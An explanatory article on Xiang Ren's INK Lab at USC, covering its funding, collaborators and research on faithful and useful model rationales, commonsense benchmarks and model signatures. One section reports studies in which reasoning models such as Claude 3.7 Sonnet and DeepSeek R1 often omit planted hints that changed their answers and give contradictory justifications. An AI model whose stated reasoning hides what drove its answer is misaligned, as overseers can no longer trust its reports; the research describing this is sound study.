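# Xiang Ren's INK Lab: students, collaborators and influence on explainable language processing

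## What is the INK Lab, and with whom does it work?

The Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery (INK) Lab is a research group in the computer science department of the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles. Xiang Ren, who also goes by Sean Ren, leads the group. It works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Much of its research is on whether language models can give true and useful reasons for their answers, and whether they have common sense.

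Ren's PhD research at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign looked at how to extract facts from large bodies of text without first paying people to label thousands of examples. The dissertation won an award in 2018 from SIGKDD, the main professional society for data mining. Ren also spent time at Stanford University, as a research scholar according to *Xiang Ren*, an undated biography from USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), or as a "postdoctoral researcher" according to *Sean (Xiang) Ren*, a profile from the cryptocurrency news company Blockworks. The lab was operating at USC by April 2018, when its online news begins.

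On a personal page, also undated, Ren gives the aims as making language systems cheaper to build and maintain, giving them common sense, and making them transparent and reliable enough for users to trust. Explanations are relevant to both the first and last aims. Labeling data costs money, but a person who labels a sentence as a complaint can, with little extra effort, also mark the words that led to that label. A model may learn more from this reason than from the label alone. In 2020 the INK Lab presented LEAN-LIFE, an annotation tool based on this idea. In April 2021 it announced a CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for early-career faculty, for "teaching machine through human explanations". Explanations thus entered the lab's work as something people give to models, and its research on explanations that models give to people developed alongside this.

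Public money, much of it from defence and intelligence agencies, pays for a good part of this. Ren lists funding from the NSF, six programmes of DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and two of IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence services. One DARPA grant, from 2019, went to building AI that mimics how children learn language. Another of the six programmes, Machine Common Sense, is more relevant here. According to Space War's *Teaching machines common sense reasoning*, an article on the programme's launch, earlier projects that tried to write everyday knowledge down by hand or collect it from the web failed because they were brittle and lacked semantic understanding. DARPA planned two approaches: models that learn about objects and places somewhat as infants do, and systems that answer questions from knowledge they gather by reading.

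USC won a four-year, $9.3 million agreement for research on machine common sense, according to AFCEA's *USC is Working on AI-Related Video and Image Processing for the Navy*. DARPA funded the agreement, which was due to end in August 2023, and the system was meant to learn from images, video and text. The notice doesn't include researchers' names, so the INK Lab's share of the money is unknown.

### Rationales, and what can be wrong with them

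Suppose someone asks a language model, "Should I leave my dripping umbrella on the bed, on the bookshelf or in the bathtub?" and its answer is "in the bathtub". A rationale is a stated reason for that answer. An extractive rationale consists of words taken from the input, perhaps "dripping" and "umbrella" here. A free-text rationale is newly written, such as "The umbrella will drip, and water won't damage a bathtub."

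Readers of the question know that water runs downwards, ruins books and soaks mattresses, even though none of this is mentioned. They use this everyday knowledge to draw conclusions without noticing. Researchers call this commonsense reasoning. It is a problem for a system that learns from text, because writers usually leave out what they expect everyone to know.

The sentence about the bathtub is plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. The model may well have answered without using any information about what water does to a mattress. Its training text may have put "dripping" near "bathtub" so often that the pairing alone decided the answer. The model was also trained on a great many good reasons, so it can write one for an answer it reached in some other way. If so, its rationale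 is plausible but unfaithful.

One test is to add that the bathtub is full of clean laundry. If the model still chooses the bathtub, and still explains that a bathtub can get wet without harm, there is reason to doubt that this consideration ever determined its choice. A single failure proves little, since the model may have overlooked the laundry, but a consistent pattern would be hard to explain that way. An extractive rationale can be checked more directly, by deleting "dripping" from the question and seeing whether the model's confidence in "bathtub" falls. This check isn't possible for a free-text rationale, because its words were never in the input. Judging whether a rationale is faithful therefore takes experiments on the model, whereas people can judge whether it is plausible just by reading it.

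A rationale can also fail to help its reader. Human utility is how much a rationale helps someone correctly answer a question they would otherwise get wrong. For example, a rationale has utility if a visitor who was about to put the umbrella on the bookshelf reads it and takes the umbrella to the bathroom instead. A faithful rationale can lack utility. "The words 'dripping' and 'bathtub' often occur together" might accurately describe the badly trained model above, but it wouldn't help the visitor decide where to put the umbrella. A plausible rationale can lack utility too, because it may tell readers only what they already knew.

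### Who brought what

Web biographies of researchers age badly, so author lists are the better evidence of who worked with Ren's group and when.

The lab's closest outside tie is with the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Ren gave a talk there on common sense in February 2022 and became a part-time visiting research scientist that April. The collaboration began before then. Yejin Choi, who led AI2's research on common sense at the time, co-authored CommonGen, the lab's 2020 test of whether models can write sensible sentences about everyday things, with Ren's student Bill Yuchen Lin as first author. Choi also co-authored the lab's 2023 study of whether rationales help people. USC students ran both projects, while Choi's group brought long experience with commonsense data and text generation. Choi has since moved to Stanford. Ren's own page still mentions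 time at AI2, but it is undated, so it is weak evidence that he still holds a post there.

Swabha Swayamdipta links the two institutions, having been a postdoctoral researcher at AI2 before joining the USC faculty. Swayamdipta and Ren have written together on explanations and, more recently, on how to tell which model produced an output. Robin Jia, another USC computer scientist, has had a narrower partnership with Ren. In 2023 they worked with Ren's student Qinyuan Ye on predicting how well a language model will do at a task before anyone tests it on that task. Jia's papers in *USC at ICLR 2026*, the university's round-up for a leading machine-learning conference (Tang, 2026), include one on a set of open models for studying memorisation and one on a test of medical chatbots, but Ren is not an author of either.

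ISI contributed knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between concepts, such as "bird – has – wings". USC ISI's undated overview *Research Areas* lists Jay Pujara, Filip Ilievski and Muhao Chen under knowledge graphs, along with CSKG, a graph of commonsense knowledge. Pujara and Ren jointly advised the doctoral student Pei Zhou, and Pujara took part in Zhou's tests of whether models' common sense survives rewording. Ilievski and Chen co-authored a method that makes a model reason through a written rationale before it answers. Chen and Ren jointly advised its first author, Peifeng Wang, according to the alumni list in LUKA Group's *Muhao Chen*. Ilievski and Chen are no longer at ISI, although its web pages may suggest otherwise. In 2023 Ilievski moved to the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and Chen to the University of California, Davis.

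Morteza Dehghani, a USC psychologist who also works in computer science, brought the lab the problem of detecting hate speech, along with data to study it. His group had collected social-media posts and had people mark which were hateful. Classifiers trained on such posts tended to treat the name of a minority group as a sign of hate. With Ren's students, the group used explanations of the classifiers' decisions to find this fault and then correct it through training. Several popular science and technology sites covered their 2020 paper. It is an early case of the lab using explanations mainly to fix a model, and only secondarily to help people understand it.

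Companies first funded the lab and later had staff co-author its papers. In 2019 alone the lab reported a JP Morgan award for interpretable knowledge reasoning, a Google award for explainable recommendation and a gift from Snapchat for interpretable language processing. Sony gave an award in March 2020 for learning from natural-language explanations, and its engineers later co-authored a paper on a tool that lets people correct a model by editing its explanations. Among the companies, Meta had the largest part in the lab's work on rationales. Its researchers co-authored the lab's main method for extracting faithful rationales and its study of explanation-based training. Amazon staff joined a 2023 project that used the written reasoning of large models to teach small ones to reason. In 2025 Apple took part in a study in which a model writes reasons for a person's survey answers to predict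 that person's other opinions. Co-authorship shows that a company's researchers found the question worth their time, though the company may not have put the method into a product.

### The lab in late 2026

The INK Lab is still active, although its news page stops in June 2022. The lab's notice that it is "actively recruiting" doctoral students and visitors was still online on 25 November 2026. The notice is undated, but it lists Ren's office in Ginsburg Hall, which USC opened in 2024, so someone has edited the page since then. In April 2026, Tang described Ren as an associate professor and a principal scientist at ISI.

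The publications are firmer evidence, and they also show that the lab's subject has changed. Tang's round-up includes *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), which was among the roughly 1% of submissions that the conference chose for oral presentation. The paper shows how to identify a model from the numbers it produces. At each step, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Nearly all current models first rescale that list, treated as a vector, to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere in many dimensions. A final matrix then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid. Since each model has its own matrix, each has its own ellipsoid, and anyone who knows the ellipsoid's shape can check whether a set of scores lies on it.

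Finlayson and colleagues tried this on four openly available models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. The model that had produced an output always fitted it best, by several orders of magnitude. Every known method of faking the signature requires an outsider to reconstruct the ellipsoid first. The computing time for that grows with the sixth power of the length of the internal list, so doubling the length multiplies the time by 64.

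The method needs the scores or the logarithms of the probabilities, which companies now seldom release. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in a sequel, *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*. They showed that the order of the tokens from most to least likely is enough, because a model can produce only a tiny share of all conceivable orders. In a toy case with seven tokens and three internal numbers, 352 of the 5,040 orders were possible. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, a small real model could no longer produce any of 100 full rankings taken from the original. They also proved that finding a matrix to match a given set of rankings is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is likely to exist. Whether someone could fake individual outputs without rebuilding the matrix is still an open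 question.

A signature of this kind can establish which model wrote an answer but not why the model gave it, so it provides a different sort of transparency from a faithful rationale. Tang also credits Swayamdipta and her students with leading the first of these papers, with Ren as a co-author, so the papers are better evidence that Ren is still active in research than of where the INK Lab is heading.

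Ren is also chief executive of Sahara AI, according to the company's *AMA* (2025). ETCentric's *AI Startup Co-Founded by USC Professor Raises New Funding* (2024) reports that he founded the company in 2023 with Tyler Zhou, a former investment director at Binance Labs, and that it is building a blockchain platform to credit and pay people whose data goes into AI models. Sahara AI had raised $43 million by August 2024.

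Ren has continued to pursue some of the lab's old concerns at Sahara AI. In *LATTICE*, a technical report that Ren signed for both Sahara AI and USC, Chan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six assistants for cryptocurrency users on 1,200 queries. They assessed how well each response would help a user understand a situation and act on it, which sounds close to human utility. But a language model graded the responses against a rubric, and although people's preferences broadly agreed with the resulting rankings, those preferences don't show whether anyone made better decisions after reading the responses. One of the six assistants was Sorin, which Bloomingbit's *Sahara AI unveils 2026 expansion roadmap* lists among Sahara's own products, so the company was evaluating its own product along with its rivals'.

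## Can a model's explanations be made faithful and useful?

In the lab's early work on explanations, people explained things to models. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*, asked crowdworkers to label sentences and say why. A crowdworker might label a restaurant review positive "because the word price is directly preceded by fair". Their system, NExT, turns each reason into a rule and applies it loosely to unlabelled text, so that "reasonable price" can count too. On a test of extracting relations, such as who founded which company, 170 explanations were as useful as about 2,500 ordinary labels. Explaining a label roughly doubled the time it took, so the 170 explanations took about as long as 340 labels.

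NExT gives a model better reasons to learn from, but it doesn't show which reasons a trained model already relies on. Ren's lab and Dehghani's group needed to know that first for their hate-speech project.

### Correcting a classifier through its explanations

Words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black" appear in hate speech and in plenty of ordinary writing. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, then a widely used language model, on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. Annotators had marked 2,027 of the posts as hateful. The classifier flagged a racist Gab post, but also a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa.

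To measure how much a word contributed, the team used sampling and occlusion, a method that Jin and Ren had developed earlier with other colleagues. Take the word "Muslim" in a post. A language model generates many alternatives for the words just around it. For each version, the method compares the classifier's score with the word in place and with the word blanked out. The average difference is the word's importance:

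φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

Here s(x) is the classifier's score for "hateful" minus its score for "not hateful". Varying the neighbouring words separates the effect of "Muslim" itself from the effect of the phrase around it.

Group names turned out to be far too important. The team therefore added a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

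L′ is the ordinary classification loss, the sum runs over the group names in the post (from a list of 25), and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the square, the penalty applies equally whether the model treats "Muslim" as a sign of hate or as a sign of innocence. The model can still use the word in combination with its context. This is an example of explanation regularization, which adds a penalty during training when a model's measured reliance on each input word differs from what people specify, in this case zero for the group names.

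The main test used 12,500 New York Times articles containing those names. The team assumed that none was hateful, apart from quotations, so every flagged article counted as a false alarm. The table gives averages over ten training runs. F1, measured on Gab posts that the model hadn't seen, is a score out of 100 that rises as the model catches more hateful posts and flags fewer harmless ones.

| Version of BERT | Hateful posts caught | F1 on Gab | News articles wrongly flagged |
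|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66.8% | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Group names deleted from all text | 60.1% | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.0% | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 69.4% | 66.7 | 9.9% |

The obvious fix, deleting the names, reduces false alarms but makes the classifier miss more hate. The strong penalty cuts false alarms by more than half without this drawback. F1 falls by about a point, well within the variation between runs. With training data from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the false-alarm rate started lower and fell from 7.7% to 4.6%.

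This result holds whether or not sampling and occlusion gives a faithful picture of the classifier, because false alarms decreased on articles that weren't used to compute φ. Few results on explanations are this easy to check. However, the method requires someone to know in advance which words to list, and Kennedy and colleagues acknowledged that their classifier couldn't handle posts that call for background knowledge or reasoning across sentences.

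*Reproducibility Report* (2021) is an attempt to repeat the hate-speech study. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) asked when explanation regularization is worth the effort. They compared six ways of scoring the mismatch between model and human, including the squared difference used in the hate-speech study. Across two tasks and six datasets, the technique had little effect on text resembling the training data but could bring large gains on unfamiliar text, even when people had given reasons for only a few examples. This fits the hate-speech result, where the big improvement was on newspaper articles. In *XMD*, Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022) built the technique into the debugging tool that the lab made with Sony. Users correct the words that drove a decision, and the tool updates the model to match.

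These methods all need to find the words that matter. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to pick them out, jointly with the classifier whose decisions it explains. Training rewarded agreement with the words people had picked and two signs of faithfulness. Removing the chosen words should make the classifier's confidence fall sharply (comprehensiveness), while keeping only those words should leave it about the same (sufficiency). On five datasets, the best version beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9% on a combined score for faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy.

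The lab used that combined score, normalized relative gain, again in two of the projects described below. It rescales each measure so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, then takes the average. This is convenient, but adding one bad method changes the other methods' scores, and a method can make up for weak faithfulness with plausibility. Training a system on comprehensiveness and sufficiency and then grading it on them is also somewhat circular. *UNIREX* acknowledged that evaluating faithfulness was still an open problem.

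### Does the answer depend on the written reason?

Deleting words from the input can't test a free-text rationale. These rationales usually come from self-rationalization, in which a model writes a rationale together with its answer, but nothing forces the two to be connected. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) splits the work between two models, so researchers can alter the text passed from one to the other.

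One of their test questions was "If you have leftover cake, where would you put it?" The options included a refrigerator, an oven and a "quandry" (misspelt in the data). In the first step, GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, receives a prompt containing seven worked examples, the question and one of the options presented as the answer. The model is frozen, meaning that its parameters never change, and the prompt doesn't indicate which option is correct. For the refrigerator, it generated a statement that refrigerators are used to store food. For the oven, it generated a statement that ovens are used to bake cakes, which is true but is no reason to put leftovers there. It described a quandary as a place for things "that you don't know". Wang and colleagues expected that it would be hard for a model to produce accurate knowledge in support of a wrong answer.

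In the second step, a model about a hundredth of the size reads the question, all the options and one rationale. It computes the probability of the option that rationale supports, averaged over the option's tokens. It repeats this for every option and picks the one with the highest score. PINTO chose the refrigerator, while the small model with ordinary training chose the oven, perhaps because cakes and ovens go together so often.

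The difference lies in some extra training on damaged rationales. Sometimes the small model can't see the rationale at all, and sometimes random words replace 30% of it. In those cases the training target is less certain. Normally the target gives the correct option a probability of 1. For damaged rationales, it mixes that with an equal share for every option:

target = (1 − ε) × (all on the correct option) + ε × (equal shares)

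With five options and ε set to 0.5, for example, the target would be 0.6 for the refrigerator and 0.1 for each other option. The small model therefore learns to be confident only when it has a good rationale.

PINTO got 61.7% of questions right on CommonsenseQA, a standard test of everyday knowledge. The same pair of models without the extra training got 59.5%, and the small model without any rationales got 58.7%. To measure faithfulness, the team trained another model to predict PINTO's answers and checked how much the rationales helped it. This score, which Peter Hase and colleagues introduced in 2020, rose from 18.8 to 24.2 with the extra training. With a stronger answering model, RoBERTa-Large, the gain disappeared on this dataset (29.5 without the extra training and 29.4 with it), although smaller gains remained on the other three datasets. High accuracy did not guarantee a high faithfulness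 score. GPT-3, a much larger model, got 73.5% right when it wrote its reasoning first, but scored only 1.4 for faithfulness.

Wang and colleagues also tested the small model with rationales that GPT-NeoX had written for a different, randomly chosen question paired with the original options. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 2.6 points, compared with 0.9 without the extra training, and they took the larger drop as a sign of greater faithfulness. That's reasonable as a comparison between two methods, but the drop is small. PINTO still scored about 59% with the wrong rationales, slightly above the model that never had any, so the question and options were usually enough to settle the answer. The wrong rationales may still have contained useful facts, though, because GPT-NeoX saw the original options and could write that refrigerators store food whatever the question was.

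A bigger drop wouldn't have proved the rationales faithful either. If an answer depends on a rationale, damaging the rationale should change the answer, or at least the model's confidence in it, but the same sensitivity can have other causes. The small model could have learned to lower its confidence whenever the rationale doesn't fit the question, or it could be reacting to the single word "store" without using the rest of the sentence. GPT-NeoX would also have written something in favour of any option, so its sentence about refrigerators is only evidence for the small model to use or ignore, and doesn't show how GPT-NeoX reached a decision. Wang and colleagues claimed only that PINTO's rationales were more faithful than those of competing methods, and most of their comparisons support that claim.

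The next year, Peifeng Wang and Ren tried a stricter method with Amazon. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a single small model to write a rationale and then answer. During training, the model sometimes receives a rationale for a wrong answer and must give that answer. Its answer therefore has to follow the content of the rationale, whereas PINTO only had to become less confident. This made the rationales more faithful at about the same accuracy.

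The same experiments show why it is risky to judge explanations by how they read. The team also trained a model on rationales written by people, then replaced half the words in the rationales it produced with random ones. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by as little as 1.1 points, so the model was largely ignoring its own rationales. Larger models were more accurate but less faithful, which the team attributed to their being better at answering without the rationale.

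Measures of this kind can also give a good score to a rationale that only restates the answer. For example, "You would put leftover cake in the refrigerator" lets anyone predict the model's answer without explaining it. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) scores a rationale by how much new information it adds in support of an answer, so empty restatements score badly.

### Do rationales help people?

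In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured whether rationales helped readers, not whether they were faithful. Crowdworkers answered a question, read a model's rationale and answered again. The team classed the rationale as useful if the person went from wrong to right, not useful if their second answer was wrong, and "unsure" if both answers were right, because the rationale might have made no difference. Five people answered each question and the majority decided. The questions came from StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that take several steps to work out, and OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science. The team chose these datasets because people don't already beat the models on them.

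On StrategyQA, 17.8% of the rationales were useful, 35.0% were not, and the usefulness of the other 47.2% was unclear. GPT-3 had the highest share of useful rationales among the three models, at 20.3%. On OpenBookQA, 15.3% of the rationales were useful, and people still answered incorrectly after reading 54.9% of them.

These numbers are poor, though the headline figure makes them look slightly worse than they are. A rationale can only be useful when people start out wrong. On StrategyQA that was true of at most 52.8% of the items (the useful and not useful ones combined), so at least a third of the rationales that could have helped did. There is also a bias in the other direction, because anyone who starts out wrong on a yes/no question and changes their answer is automatically right, and some people might switch just because they are asked again.

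A rationale can be useful even if it is false. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The rationale put the start of that movement in the late 1600s instead of around 1920, but it counted as useful because it still led people to the correct answer, "yes".

Joshi and colleagues tested whether either of two cheaper measures could replace the crowdworkers. They compared the usefulness of a model's rationales with whether the model had answered correctly and with how closely each rationale resembled one written by a person. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, correctness scored 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OpenBookQA, while resemblance scored 0.041 and 0.055. Neither measure was of practical use for predicting whether a rationale would help. T5-Large, the most accurate of the three models on StrategyQA, also had the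 highest share of rationales that were not useful.

The team's better measure came from noticing that people who had read a useful rationale also did better on related questions. For example, a rationale giving the areas of the Kremlin and Disneyland helps people judge whether one fits inside the other and also which is bigger. The team had a small language model answer such related questions with and without the rationale, and turned the results into a score called GEN-U. Its association with human utility was 0.227, which they admitted is still low. Training T5-Large to increase this score raised the share of useful rationales from 15.1% to 17.0% and cut the share that were not useful from 44.1% to 40.2%, but accuracy fell by two points. Joshi has continued to work on the problem, and in *publications* lists a 2025 study with Ren, *ELI-Why*, on how well models' explanations work as teaching.

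Some of the same people then tried to improve several qualities of a rationale at once. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, started with T5-Large and trained it on rationales from GPT-3. Their method, MaRio, then has the small model write many rationales, scores them and labels each with a tag for its score on each quality. The model learns what text goes with which tag, so that users can later ask for text with the top tags. The rewards were:

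- Plausibility, which is how likely a separate model thinks it that the rationale is true.
- Diversity, which falls when phrases repeat.
- Consistency, which is how much the rationale raises another model's probability for the correct answer.
- Correctness of the final answer.

Human judges compared MaRio's rationales with those of the same small model after ordinary training. Most judges preferred only MaRio's on 83.2% of StrategyQA questions and on 66.6% to 75.3% of questions in each of the four other datasets. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 57.6% to 65.1%.

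The large preference reflects plausibility. The judges saw the correct answer along with the two rationales and said which they would accept. Because they didn't have to answer anything themselves, the result provides little evidence about human utility, which the team left for future work. "Consistency" here measures support for the correct answer, not faithfulness. If the model answers "no" but writes an excellent case for "yes", the rationale gets full marks when "yes" is right. The team chose this measure deliberately because a rationale for a wrong answer would mislead readers. But it means MaRio's training could produce better-looking rationales without making them any truer to how the model decides.

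Ramnath and colleagues also reported that badly chosen rewards led to poor rationales. When they rewarded only factual accuracy, the model, asked whether a snow leopard can swim, wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. When they added a reward for variety, the model produced unfinished rationales instead.

### What reasoning models leave out

All these experiments predate today's commercial reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning is far better than anything T5 could write, and it clearly helps the models solve hard problems, but this doesn't show that it contains the considerations that decided the answer.

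Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The team included Hase, whose score the lab had used for PINTO and SCOTT. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, and looked at cases where the hint made the model switch to the hinted option. The hint had therefore influenced the answer in all of these cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of them on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off well short of full disclosure.

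This test differs from damaging a rationale, and a model could pass one and fail the other. Its answer might depend on every step it writes, even though the steps leave out the hint that led to them. PINTO and SCOTT were designed to stop models from ignoring their rationales, and neither would detect such an omission.

Planted hints are artificial, so it matters how often the problem arises without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model said "yes" to both and gave a sensible-looking argument each time. The researchers found a systematic pattern of such contradictions in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The better models seldom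 contradict themselves this way, but the test can't detect an influence that leaves the two answers consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low rate is therefore compatible with its failure to mention most of Anthropic's hints.

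## What did the lab show about common sense in language models?

In 2019 the INK Lab built a question-answering system, partly with money from DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme. The system drew its explanations from a database instead of having a model make them up, so that people could check each fact. A year later the lab published evidence that these explanations can also be misleading.

### Finding reasons in a knowledge graph

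Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *KagNet*, connected a language model to ConceptNet, a large knowledge graph of everyday facts. They tested the system on CommonsenseQA, which has 12,102 questions with five options each. One question is "Where do adults use glue sticks?" The answer is "office", but "classroom" is a tempting mistake. KagNet takes one option at a time and works as follows:

1. It matches words in the question and the option to concepts in the graph. The matching is crude. In "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?" it picks up "sort", which is irrelevant, and "close", which could also mean "shut".
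2. It looks for paths of up to three links between each question concept and each option concept.
3. It removes doubtful paths. A separate model scores how credible each link is, and KagNet multiplies the scores along the path. Dropping paths that scored below 0.15 left about two-thirds of them.
4. A neural network turns each remaining path into a vector (a list of numbers) and decides how much attention to give it. For paths v₁, v₂ and so on between the same two concepts, the summary is α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where the weights α add up to 1. The network then weighs the pairs of concepts against each other in the same way.
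5. It combines the result with the language model's reading of the text and gives the option a score between 0 and 1. The option with the highest score is the answer.

The explanation comes from the weights in the fourth step. A user finds the pairs of concepts with the most weight, then reads the top one or two paths for each. For the glue stick, a path might run from "glue stick" through "stationery" to "office". Lin and colleagues wrote that the weights make the system "transparent and interpretable", but their evidence was a worked example in which the top paths looked relevant. They didn't check whether the answer depended on what those paths meant.

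KagNet got 58.9% of the official test questions right, the best published result in May 2019. BERT-Large, the language model inside it, got 56.7% after ordinary training, and people got 88.9%. But when the team replaced BERT with RoBERTa, which had been trained on much more text, the graph raised accuracy on the development questions only from 77.47% to 77.56%. KagNet also had trouble with negation and with questions that required comparing several plausible options.

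These scores are now out of date. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports 91% for its own 27-billion-parameter model on 200 CommonsenseQA questions, slightly above the old human score. The test still separates small models from large ones, since a model with 0.8 billion parameters got 54.5%. It is much less useful for comparing the best models, because with 200 questions, chance alone could explain the gap between 91% and the next model's 89%.

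### What happens when the graph is wrong?

If a model reasons from the facts in a graph, false facts should cause it to make more mistakes. Raman, Chan and colleagues tested this on two models related to KagNet in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020). They trained each model with the true graph, froze it, altered the whole graph and tested the model again.

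Most of the alterations followed simple rules, such as swapping the labels of two links. But for one version, the team trained a program by trial and error to relabel links. They limited it to very implausible labels and rewarded it when the model's answers stayed close to the correct ones. For example, it changed "print – is the opposite of – handwritten" to "print – does not desire – handwritten".

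The table shows the accuracy of MHGRN, a model that Ren's lab had developed after KagNet. The other model's results were similar.

| What the model had to work with | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no graph | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| True graph | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Labels swapped between links | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Least plausible label on each link | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Links moved to unrelated concepts | 52.2% | 67.0% |
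| All but ten links deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Labels chosen by the trained program | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Zeros in place of the graph's summary | 54.0% | 66.4% |

The OpenBookQA results are strong evidence against the idea that the model reasons from facts. The graph appeared to add six points, but the model kept nearly all of that gain with almost the entire graph deleted, and 4.4 points with zeros in place of the summary. Most of the improvement didn't come from the facts that a user would read in the explanation.

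The results on CommonsenseQA are less clear. The simple alterations wiped out the whole gain, as expected if the model used the graph. Only the trained program's alterations preserved part of it, a little over half. Since the program was trained to find changes that kept the answers right, it may have found false labels that happened to lead this particular model to the right answers. So a model that answers well from a nonsensical graph may still use a sensible one.

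Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate MHGRN's top paths for 30 questions from each dataset that the model had answered correctly. With the true graph, the paths scored about 0.36 out of 1 for making sense, but only 0.08 (CommonsenseQA) and 0.11 (OpenBookQA) for relevance to the question and option. The raters agreed only slightly, and they also rated paths to wrong options, which may have no good path. Even so, these scores are poor for paths meant to explain a correct answer.

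A highly weighted path shows which stored facts counted most in the summary of the graph, but not how much the summary counted compared with the text, or whether the network used the path's meaning or some cruder property, such as its length.

Raman and colleagues left open what information the models were using from the graph. In *GNN is a Counter?* (2021), a team led by Kuan Wang at Georgia Tech offered an answer. They pruned the graph networks of KagNet, MHGRN and a third system to see which parts they could remove without losing accuracy. They could remove the vectors that represent each concept's meaning, but the types of the links mattered.

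They then built a replacement that stores a single number for each concept and link and adds them up across the graph. It has about 3,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 700,000 in KagNet's graph network, yet it beat every existing graph network they compared it with on both datasets. So the earlier networks may have been doing little more than counting how many links of each type connect a question to an option. That could explain why scrambling the labels hurt accuracy on CommonsenseQA, but not why it hardly mattered on OpenBookQA.

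Ren's lab tried to make better use of knowledge graphs by teaching models when to rely on them. For *SalKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the team compared models with and without a graph on each training question. They marked the graph as useful if it raised the probability of the right answer, or lowered that of a wrong one, by more than a set amount. They marked individual concepts and paths in a similar way, then trained the model to predict the marks and focus on the useful parts. This raised scores on CommonsenseQA by up to 2.76 points. But the marks are based on the correct answers, so they indicate which facts should help, not which ones the model relied on.

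### How many legs does a bird have?

RoBERTa's success without a graph suggested that language models had already learned much of this knowledge from their training text. *Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested one part that is easy to check, knowledge of numerical facts. Its dataset, NumerSense, consists of sentences with a missing number word, such as "A bird usually has ___ legs." Other sentences cover the number of faces on a cube or days in a week. The model ranks twelve words, "no" and the numbers from zero to ten, and is scored on its first choice.

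The team started with 1,131 sentences that several graduate students had checked. They added versions with an extra adjective that shouldn't affect the answer, for a total of 3,145 test items. They used a separate set of 10,492 sentences for training.

BERT-Large predicted that a bird has "four" legs. To find out why, the team replaced "bird" with each of 1,000 random words. On average, BERT still gave "four" a probability of 39%, against 18% for "two", so it had largely learned to associate "legs" with "four". In another sentence, adding "round" before "wheels" changed its answer from "four" to "two".

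The best model, RoBERTa-Large with extra training, got 54.1% of the original sentences right. People got 89.7% from memory and 96.3% when they could look things up. RoBERTa's score fell to 47.5% when the test included the versions with added adjectives, or about 44% on those versions alone. This comparison is the most informative part of the test, because a model that can correctly fill in how many wheels a car has should give the same answer when the sentence calls them round.

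NumerSense mostly measures recall of small exact numbers. Some items are hard to call common sense, such as "There are no princes in the United States," and others are arithmetic, such as "I will be ten next year, as I am nine now." The fill-in-the-blank format also suits models like BERT, which are trained that way, better than today's chat models.

No one seems to have published NumerSense scores for the leading models of 2026. These models very probably know how many legs a bird has, but it is unclear whether the test can still distinguish between them. Researchers have turned to other number skills. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from two older mathematics tests, which models have nearly mastered, to newer diagnostic ones such as NumericBench and GSM-Symbolic, and NumerSense is in neither group.

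### Writing a sentence that makes sense

A language model can store many facts and still combine them badly. In *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), which the lab made with AI2, a model must write a sentence that uses all of three to five everyday words. For "dog, frisbee, catch, throw", a good answer is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it", but models of the time wrote about dogs throwing frisbees.

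The dataset has 35,141 sets of words and 77,449 sentences. The word sets and training sentences come from photo and video captions, and crowdworkers wrote the sentences for development and testing. The team made sure no two words in a test set had appeared together in a training set. A model that had seen "apple" with "tree", for instance, might have to work out that pears also grow on trees.

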